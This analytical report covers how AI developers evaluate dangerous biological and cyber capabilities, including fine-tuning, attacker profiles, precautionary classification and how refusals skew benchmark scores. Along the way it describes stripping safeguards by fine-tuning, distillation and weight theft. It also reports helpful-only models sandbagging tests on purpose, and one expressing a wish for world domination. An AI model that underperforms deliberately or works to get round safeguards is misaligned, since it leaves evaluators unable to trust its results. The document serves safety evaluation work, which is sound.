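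The developer could avoid this by using the score of 30 to decide what safeguards customers should face and the score of 60 to decide how well to protect the weights. Adler would then get the test he wants for closed models, and the developer would not have to restrict customers because of something only a thief could do. But the developer would have to pay for fine-tuning, losing the saving that made the rule attractive.

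Attackers may also obtain part of a model's ability without breaking in. OpenAI told CNA that it was seeing groups try to distil its models, which means training another model on the original's answers. The copy may be weaker than the original, but its owner can fine-tune it without going through OpenAI. Testing the original model with only the access customers have does not measure what such a copy could do.

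### Weights released later

A developer may sell access to a closed model for a year and then decide to publish its weights. The access-matching rule works fairly well in this case, because the developer controls the release date and can run the additional test first. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can warrant a new assessment. Waiting may improve the test, since testers can use training methods and scaffolds that did not exist when the model first went on sale.

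When the developer considers publishing the weights, it may rely on its old result, especially if the model now looks weak beside its successors and a year of sales has passed without a known disaster. That year provides little evidence about what attackers could do with the weights, because customers used the model behind filters and could not train it.

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. This could make an open-weight release easier to justify, but it does not reduce the need to test models by fine-tuning them. To show that releasing its own model would add little risk, OpenAI would need to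 know what attackers could make from both models.

### Which attacker to assume

Two developers can follow the access-matching rule and still test at different levels because they imagine different attackers. Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from less than a day to more than six months.

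Zhang would match elicitation to the attacker's technical skill. Tests for "Basic" tier attackers might use only prompts that try to get past refusals, while tests for "Expert" tier attackers could include fine-tuning. The attackers between these tiers are people who can run a model on their own equipment and people who can build automated workflows around one.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and has pursued the plan for several months. This student already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps participants with expertise to handle planning and logistics. A test of whether the model can teach biology to beginners would not measure this danger.

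The example also shows how uncertain these ratings are. Zhang says the student has minimal experience with AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits "Basic", but rates the student "Intermediate", the tier of people who run their own models. A Basic attacker would face a commercial product's filters, while an Intermediate one could run an open-weight model without any.

The student cannot fine-tune on either rating, so a test matched to this profile would leave out fine-tuning even before an open-weight release. That would be a mistake, because someone else can fine-tune the model and post the result for the student to download. Casper and colleagues reported that people have already done this thousands of times to disable safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to consider the most skilled person who might share a modified version, as well as the person who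 might use it. Far fewer people may be willing to share a model they have trained to help make weapons than one that refuses less, so the developer still has to judge how much task-specific training to expect.

The attacker's budget is just as hard to settle. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars, but Zhang, citing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier. A developer that assumes a typical terrorist budget could therefore stop after removing the refusals, while one that assumes a budget like Aum Shinrikyo's would have to attempt the large-scale fine-tuning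 too.

Parts of OpenAI's framework support each choice. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on that scale may be more likely to come from a rare, rich group than from a typical one. But the framework's High threshold for biology concerns novices, and OpenAI associates that threshold with terrorism by non-state actors using known threats. A novice might have very little money or belong to a wealthy organisation.

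Zhang does not expect developers to agree on one attacker, but proposes that they publish their attacker profiles before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they know its results, and that an outside body check whether the tests followed them. This would prevent a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying score. It would also help outsiders interpret their own results. If the developer in the example had assumed an attacker with $50,000, and the university group had raised the score to 60 for $5,000, the developer could not reply that the group had spent more than a realistic attacker would.

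## The view that the released system, or an assumed danger level, is what counts

Two other arguments for giving fine-tuned results less weight apply whichever attacker a developer has in mind. The first is that a developer should judge the system with its safeguards in place, because that is the version the public uses. The second is that a developer who already assumes its model has crossed a capability threshold gains little from proving it. Neither argument works for a company that wants to publish its model's weights, because both rely on safeguards that users could then remove.

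### Judging the system people use

The reasoning for judging the released system borrows from engineering the idea of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, describe this reasoning in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* before arguing against it. On this view, a developer needs only one convincing argument, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the released system reliably refuses to use it, and can then stop testing.

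This view has become more attractive because developers now sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but only approved organisations can use it, for biology and drug development. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. A single score for the shared weights would not show this difference.

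However, anyone who gets past the additional safeguards on Fable can use abilities that Anthropic meant to keep from general users. A developer that tests only the safeguarded product does not know how much harm that person could do.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI wants companies to report both what a model can do without safeguards and how often the safeguarded version complies with dangerous requests. In March 2025, its researchers illustrated the proposal with four models from 2024.

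The researchers had no access to refusal-free versions, so they estimated each model's ability by testing its released version on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could contribute to dangerous abilities, but they are harmless enough that they rarely trigger safeguards. To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, like those of someone trying to make a chemical weapon. They kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe, and used another program to judge whether each model had complied.

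| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) interpret these results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* using limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary and only illustrative.

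Knowledge scores alone would not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, so under these limits OpenAI would need to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before offering it to anyone, while it could sell access to o1 if it kept the weights secure. o1 would also look like Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance rates alone, although an attacker who removed o1's refusals would have a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini.

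The researchers also consider a knowledge limit of 80%. All four models pass under that limit, and a developer that measured only knowledge might see no problem with GPT-4o. But its high compliance rate would still be a warning that the same safeguards could fail in a more capable successor.

The compliance rates are rough because there were only 39 requests, so a rate of 10–15% means a model complied with about four to six. The researchers don't describe any attempt to get past the refusals with jailbreaks, so o1's low rate measures how it responds to someone who simply asks.

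Refusals do not appear to have lowered the knowledge scores. The researchers found that refusal rates on the multiple-choice questions were "vanishingly small". They also tested five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning them to stop refusing. Fine-tuning reduced the models' refusal rates on the open-ended requests from between 46% and 84% to between 3% and 21%. Their multiple-choice scores changed by at most two percentage points. Accuracy on the open-ended requests fell for three models, rose for one and stayed the same for one, but the researchers were less confident that the open-ended scores measured dangerous ability.

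The Llama test compared the released models with refusal-free variants. It did not try to teach the models chemistry, so it does not show what task-specific fine-tuning would add. That omission matters for FAR.AI's suggestion that, under the 60% limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be safe even as an open-weight model. Claude was only about five points below the limit, and someone with the weights could have trained it on chemistry.

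Testing only the safeguarded model was especially misleading in one case from FAR.AI's review of company reports. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. At the time, its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data. FAR.AI says this made the safeguards trivial to remove. Google had therefore tested a safer system than some of its customers could make.

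Results for a safeguarded system can also go out of date. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, repeatedly tested models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts between 6 October and 5 November 2026 (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). Most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. That change probably made the model more useful to biologists. It also means that a refusal rate measured on the day of release may not describe the product a month later.

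### Assuming that a model is dangerous

A developer can avoid relying on an uncertain score through precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having crossed a threshold even though the evidence is inconclusive.

ChatGPT agent is an OpenAI model that can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for a user. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although the company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

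The test results were mixed. The refusal-free version with web browsing was better than any other model compared at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median PhD scientist's 42%. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while the older o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each tried a refusal-free version for three to five hours. They thought it could significantly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

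OpenAI said its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and it believed that several improvements that each looked minor could together move a model across it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

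Once OpenAI classifies a model as High, it has to provide the same safeguards however far the model is above the threshold. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised a closed model's score from 30 to 60, past the warning level of 50. If the developer had already assumed that the model was dangerous, the score of 60 would not change its classification. The developer could skip the fine-tuned test and spend the money on looking for weaknesses in its filters.

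If a model is less dangerous than assumed, biologists face unnecessary refusals. Developers that use precautionary classification accept these refusals because treating a dangerous model as safe would mean selling it without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had made a similar choice two months before ChatGPT agent. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them. OpenAI then treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and described the decision as similar to the one for ChatGPT agent.

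By late 2026, OpenAI had more evidence for the High classification. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High level in three of four biology tests after OpenAI adjusted the scores for refusals. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This statement is firmer than the one about ChatGPT agent, so there is even less reason to fine-tune the models only to find out whether they are High.

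Other companies still use more cautious wording. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of the company's thresholds, as Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

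A developer can assume a danger level instead of testing for it only if it then provides the matching safeguards. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, accuses OpenAI of failing to do this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity, and the group argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against OpenAI's intentions.

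### Safety claims that now depend on safeguards

Precautionary classification changes what a company has to prove. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) observed that until about May 2025, AI companies defended their releases by saying the models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now had to show that their safeguards could stop customers from misusing the models and that their security could stop extremists from stealing the weights.

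Stein-Perlman thought the evidence for these claims was uneven. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete safety case, while Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its filters. xAI said that its models refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman found that one did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately made its safeguards narrow.

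For a company in this position, evidence about its filters and security can matter more than another capability score. If an outsider fine-tunes the model and it scores above the High level, the result does not contradict the company, which already said the model might be that capable. An easy and reliable way past the filters would be more serious, because it would undermine the company's stated reason for releasing the model.

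### The next threshold

Assuming that a model has crossed one threshold does not settle whether it has crossed the next. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons. Precaution does not justify the CB-2 judgement, because that is a claim that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic therefore needs to show that it tried hard enough to find that ability.

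Anthropic said its CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models. When a decision is that unclear, a modest improvement from task-specific fine-tuning might reverse it.

Anthropic has also changed its description of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold previously described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but substituting for such specialists sounds harder than assisting a team, so a test that was adequate for the old wording might not measure the abilities that matter under the new one.

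OpenAI also tests models separately against each of its biological thresholds. For ChatGPT agent, experts from the company Signature Science tried to design new biological threats using a version of the model without safeguards. They rated none of their sessions as Critical. The model could combine published research well, but it did not significantly help them design threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for High biological capability and another for Critical.

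A developer could assume that its model has crossed the higher threshold as well. gentic.news reports that Anthropic applied protections for both CB-1 and CB-2 to Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. But this approach becomes more restrictive at higher levels. OpenAI's requirements for Critical models also apply during development, so a company that assumed every new model was Critical might have to slow or stop its own research. That gives it a strong reason to rely on tests instead, and to want low results from them.

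In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already placed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at Critical, its highest level, so testing fine-tuned versions on hacking could not raise their classification. The results could still help OpenAI decide how strong the safeguards need to be, since two Critical models may differ greatly in what they can do.

### When safeguards fail or weights leak

SecureBio found a weakness in one of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards shortly before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. One early version had its biological filters switched off but was still supposed to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, it rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. The versions with all the safeguards refused every time.

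SecureBio would have missed the problem if it had tested only the system customers would use. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access.

This is also evidence for OpenAI's use of several layers, because the filters still protected the production versions when the refusals were weak. OpenAI says that it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development. If every layer failed, the damage would depend on what the model could do, so a developer may still want to test its capabilities thoroughly after assuming that it is dangerous.

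Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that companies needed to protect their current models against organised criminals, who might steal the weights and publish them. He guessed that OpenAI's security fell short of this and thought Google DeepMind's did too.

*ChatGPT Agent* said that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to meet its own security standard for High models when it released ChatGPT agent. It described the standard as so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. If the weights leaked, the developer might have no estimate of what a thief could train the model to do, because it had considered testing this unnecessary.

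## How refusals distort capability scores in both directions

To know what a thief could do with its model, a developer needs the score the model would get if it tried every question. A test does not measure this score directly when the model refuses some questions. The testers must decide how to count the refusals, and their decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Three scores from one test

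Suppose a test has N questions. A model answers C of them correctly and refuses R, so it attempts N − R. If the model had tried the refused questions, it would have got X of them right. Testers can count N, C and R but cannot observe X.

A model that could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions might refuse 40, including 10 it would have got right, and answer 50 of the other 60 correctly.

| Score | Formula | Example |
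|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over all questions (refusals count as failures) | C / N | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Correct answers over questions attempted (refusals dropped) | C / (N − R) | 50 / 60 = 83% |
| Score if the model attempted every question | (C + X) / N | (50 + 10) / 100 = 60% |

Counting refusals as failures can only make a model look less capable than it is, because it gives no credit for refused questions the model could have answered correctly. Dropping refused questions can cause an error in either direction, unless the model would do equally well on the questions it refused and the questions it attempted. In the example, the model would get 25% of the refused questions right, compared with 83% of the others. Dropping the refused questions therefore overstates its score by the refusal rate multiplied by the difference between these success rates, or 0.4 × 58 points, which is about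 23 points. A model that refuses mostly advanced laboratory questions will probably look too capable if testers drop those questions, because they tend to be hard as well as dangerous.

Testers cannot observe X, but it must lie between 0 and R. The score on all the questions must therefore lie between C/N and (C + R)/N, or between 50% and 90% in the example. The distance between these bounds is the refusal rate. If the developer's warning level is 95%, the developer can conclude that the model is below it despite the refusals. If the level is 70%, the model could be above or below it, and the developer has to find out what the model would do with the 40 questions it refused.

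The lower bound is often too low for multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that guessed on all 40 refused questions would get about 10 right, which would raise its score to 60%.

### Refusals scored as failures

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave AI models 39 hacking challenges from cybersecurity competitions. Each model had three runs at each challenge, or 117 in all, and could spend up to $2.10 on a run. The researchers stopped a run when they detected a refusal and counted refused runs as failures. Their counts also give the score with refusals dropped and the bounds:

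| Model | Runs refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94% | 100% | 94–100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79% | 87% | 79–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 66% | 99% | 66–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9% | 100% | 9–100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | No score | 0–100% |

Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, has the lowest score, 9%, when refusals count as failures. It solved the challenge in all 11 runs that it did not refuse, so its score is 100% when refusals are excluded. But those 11 runs could have come from as few as four challenges, so 100% is no better an estimate of its ability than 9%.

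Fable's offensive score of zero doesn't measure its hacking ability. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the score to a policy filter. They also gave the models a defensive task, investigating attacks on a company's network. Fable refused in only 5 of 93 runs and earned 88% of the points, while Sol earned 91% without refusing. The questions had been public for years, so the models may have seen some answers in training, but both clearly know far more about hacking than their offensive scores suggest.

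Under the same scoring rule, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one test because it refused.

Counting refusals as failures makes sense in ordinary tests. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, does so to stop models from raising their accuracy by skipping difficult items. A hospital choosing a model needs one that answers. But a developer checking for dangerous abilities needs to avoid underestimating the model, and the rule gives false reassurance because it scores a refusal as if the model lacked the ability.

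### Answers from another model

Some refusals no longer look like refusals because a weaker model answers instead. When Anthropic's filters flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work. If testers connected to Fable through their own software, they got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus.

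Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes frequent refusals on biology and hacking questions, which led the company, an independent tester, to use the fallback. With the fallback, Fable scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered that score to 56%, but lowered Fable's overall score across Vals AI's main tests only from 75.1% to 74.9%. An average over many subjects can hide the effect of refusals when, as here, the refusals are concentrated in the few subjects that matter for safety.

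Artificial Analysis (2026), which also ranks models, likewise included fallback answers. It recorded them in about 8% of the tasks used to calculate Fable 5's leading score of 64.9, mostly science questions.

A blended score, which includes tasks that fallback models helped with, can reveal little about the original model's ability. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, scored 22.9% on SRE Bench. Fallback models had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and counting those as failures reduced the score to 10.7%. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. If it had handled all 262 alone, it could have scored anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. The blended score is a better lower bound than 10.7% if Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well as the fallback models, which is likely if they are weaker but not certain on every task.

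### Evasive answers

A model can also avoid a question without openly refusing, by answering only the harmless part, speaking in generalities or recommending an expert. Testers who mark such a response as wrong leave it out of R. In the example, if they mistook 35 of the 40 refusals for wrong answers, they would calculate an upper bound of 55%, which is below the model's true score of 60%.

Safety refusals are hard to tell apart from other failures to answer, even for testers who look for them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, used a second model to sort 4,065 apparent refusals into safety refusals, complaints about insufficient information, and everything else. When the researchers read responses from the last group, they thought most could count as safety refusals. In one, Phi-4 said users could not rely on it for election matters and recommended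 official sources.

Refusals can also be partial. A model may give two correct steps of a five-step procedure and then decline to continue. If testers require a complete answer, they record a failure, even though the model may have known all five steps. RAG-Safety-Bench gives credit for partial procedures that materially advance the user towards the capability, but this doesn't measure whether the model knew the steps it withheld.

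### Refusal-free variants that lost ability

Testing a refusal-free variant removes most of this uncertainty, as long as making the variant did not damage the model. FAR.AI measured this damage by comparing Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after weakening their refusals (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*).

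As in FAR.AI's study of four commercial models, they measured knowledge with harmless WMDP questions, now on biology and hacking as well as chemistry, and compliance with a separate set of dangerous requests. They added a measure of general answer quality, for which they asked 100 trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the replies. They made three fine-tuned copies of each model in different ways, so the table gives the range across the copies where their scores differ:

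| Model and parameters | Biology knowledge: original → fine-tuned | Compliance with dangerous biology requests: original → fine-tuned | Answer quality: original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 26–58% | 80% → 58–73% |
| Llama-3, 3B | 66% → 66–67% | 3% → 64–70% | 89% → 73–76% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 73% → 73–74% | 0% → 73–86% | 93% → 70–83% |
| Llama-3, 70B | 82% → 81–82% | 18% → 66–78% | 97% → 84–90% |
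| Llama-3, 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 60–80% | 97% → 89–92% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 51% → 45–55% | 74% → 51–66% | 69% → 55–57% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 67% → 66–67% | 75% → 62–79% | 87% → 68–71% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 75% → 74–75% | 43% → 91–98% | 93% → 77–88% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 81% → 80–82% | 20% → 95% | 95% → 83–88% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 84% → 80–84% | 21% → 92–97% | 97% → 84–89% |

The biology scores of most models barely changed. The smallest Qwen model was an exception: one copy lost six points and another gained four. The larger Qwen models tended to lose more on hacking questions than on biology. The original 72B model answered 63% of the hacking questions correctly, and one fine-tuned copy answered 54%.

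Answer quality fell in every fine-tuned copy. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the loss as typically 10 to 30 points, although the table shows losses of 5 to 23. With only 100 trivia questions, chance could explain a five-point drop but not the 23-point drop in the 8B Llama model. Multiple-choice scores alone would not have revealed that drop, since the copy did as well as the original on biology. A developer that used such a copy to test long written answers or multi-step tasks could badly underestimate the original model.

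Refusals can be removed with a smaller loss of quality. Copies that the researchers made compliant without fine-tuning lost at most five points. The largest Llama model also lost less than the small ones, so the error may be smaller for developers of the biggest models, but tests of two model families cannot establish that.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's knowledge and compliance rates to get a measure they call effective dangerous capabilities. After fine-tuning, this measure rises from about 0.01 to at most 0.33 for the 1B Llama model, and from about 0.03 to at most 0.68 for the 405B model. They call the increase the safety gap and conclude that it widens as models get larger.

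This measure is equivalent to scoring refusals as failures, because C/N equals the share of questions attempted times the success rate on those attempts. Nearly all of the increase comes from compliance. Fine-tuning did not increase the 405B model's knowledge of biology, so a wide safety gap does not mean that fine-tuning made the model more capable. The product also relies on models answering dangerous requests as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if models do worse on the dangerous ones.

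### Side effects of helpful-only training

A variant may keep the original model's knowledge and still perform differently on a test. In 2026, researchers in two AI safety programs, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied five helpful-only models. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), and two were based on Qwen.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. A tester who assumes that helpful-only models never refuse will record these refusals as inability.

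The helpful-only Opus 4.5 was also more prone to sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems and a goal, and let them see information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus gave poor answers much more often than the ordinary version. In its written reasoning, it put the goal ahead of accuracy, whereas the ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less. Sandbagging could lower a dangerous-capability score if the test gave the model a reason to do badly.

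The Qwen models showed that a model can stop refusing without becoming more accurate. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the ordinary Qwen3.5 refused or gave the government's view in 93.5% of its answers, including the 21% that were outright refusals. A refusal-free version gave the government's view in 96.5% of its answers. A grader counting only refusals would have seen a large improvement.

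The study also found less direct problems. Most of the helpful-only models agreed with users who expressed delusions, which could lower their scores on questions about finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Three showed signs of misalignment, meaning they expressed or pursued harmful aims nobody had asked for. Jinx, one of the Qwen-based models, sometimes suggested crimes and expressed a desire for world domination.

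To find the cause, the researchers trained several variants of their own. Simple training against refusals produced many of the same problems, while the same amount of training on harmless data did not produce high compliance or severe misalignment. More elaborate training, meant to give the model a consistent character, reduced most of the problems, but the models still agreed with delusions. One version of this training also increased sandbagging, occasionally even when the model had no assigned goal.

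This evidence gives developers reasons to check a helpful-only model before trusting its low score on a test of biological or hacking ability, but it doesn't measure how many points such a model loses. Developers may need to check again after task-specific fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training, and up to three times as often after training on some harmless data sets.

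### Scores that come out too high

The most common upward error comes from excluding refusals from the score, as in the example where a true score of 60% became 83%. This is less misleading if testers publish the refusal rate next to the score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity work, leaves refused and failed runs out of the pass rate but reports refusals separately as a share of all attempts.

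When refusals are rare, how testers count them hardly affects the score. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well models can break into computer systems, found 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages that produce attack code. It reran those cases instead of counting the refusals as failures. Even without the reruns, the lowest and highest possible scores would have been less than one percentage point apart.

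Leaving many refused questions out of the score also means that two scores on the same test may cover different questions. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology test when run in one piece of testing software, and 16.8% of the time in another. If LatchBio had scored only the questions Fable answered, the software with more refusals might have produced the higher score by leaving an easier set of questions.

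A grader can also give credit for a refusal. Some tests include unanswerable questions to check whether a model will invent an answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), for example, counts declining such a question as correct if the model gives the right reason. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in a biology test are unanswerable, and the grader accepts any refusal on them. A model that refuses everything scores 20% without showing any knowledge of biology. A refusal-free variant that attempts those 20 questions may then score lower than the original even if its ability has not changed, which makes it look as if removing the refusals damaged the model.

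Training a model to stop refusing may also teach it the task, for example if a developer trains it on good answers to difficult virology questions. There is little sign of this in the Safety Gap results, where no fine-tuned copy except the smallest Qwen model gained more than two points on any of the three knowledge tests. Longer training on expert material could raise scores much more, and the developer would then have reached level five while believing it was testing at level three.

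### Unequal comparisons

Refusals can distort the difference between two scores even when each score is accurate for the system tested. Some studies compare people who use a new model with a control group that uses an older one. Suppose people with the new model complete 50% of a set of planning tasks, and the control group completes 30% because the older model often refuses. If the older model had answered, the control group would have completed 45%. The new model appears to add 20 percentage points, although its greater ability accounts for only 5. A before-and-after test of a single model has the same flaw if the earlier version refuses and the later one does not.

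UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), faced this problem in July 2026 when they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the American closed models with their system-level filters switched off, although customers use them with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

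In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models in earlier tests. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which reached step 11 of the network attack.

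The institutes relaxed external safeguards only for the American models, which made the comparison more equal because Kimi K3 could already attempt the tasks. OpenAI has described relaxing such safeguards as common practice in tests of dangerous capabilities, and both it and Anthropic did so when they tested each other's models. If the American models still refused some steps on their own, their scores would be too low and their true lead over Kimi K3 would be even larger.

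With the filters on, the models' ranking could have been reversed. Kassianik and colleagues tested the models as customers can get them, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 86%, compared with 9% for Sol and zero for Fable. Reading these figures as capability scores would suggest that a Chinese model had far overtaken the best American ones. The figures are still useful for judging which model would give an ordinary customer more help with an attack.

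Once Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, anyone could fine-tune the model for hacking, which they could not do with the closed models. The institutes describe no such fine-tuning, so the step 17 result may understate what attackers could later get from Kimi K3. They call their results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the 41 browser flaws and is less certain than their estimates for the other models. The simulated network also had no defenders.

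### Checks that separate refusal from inability

The simplest check is for developers to publish the number of questions, correct answers and refusals, so that readers can calculate upper and lower bounds on the score. METR has asked developers to report refusal rates.

A refusal count is only as accurate as the method used to detect refusals. Kassianik and colleagues searched for apologies and policy phrases and used the provider's record of filtered responses. Searching for phrases is easy, but it can miss a polite evasion or mistake an honest "I can't solve this" for a refusal. For some tasks, BioSecBench-Refusal used a model to read the whole record of each run. It also counted the model's refusals separately from the provider's blocks, which shows whether the developer needs to switch off a filter or use a different variant. Outsiders can sometimes infer the difference from timing. LatchBio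 found that most refusals on its biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggested that a filter had stopped the request before the model could work on it. People still need to read a sample of the responses, because automated sorting can misclassify them, as it did with apparent refusals in RAG-Safety-Bench.

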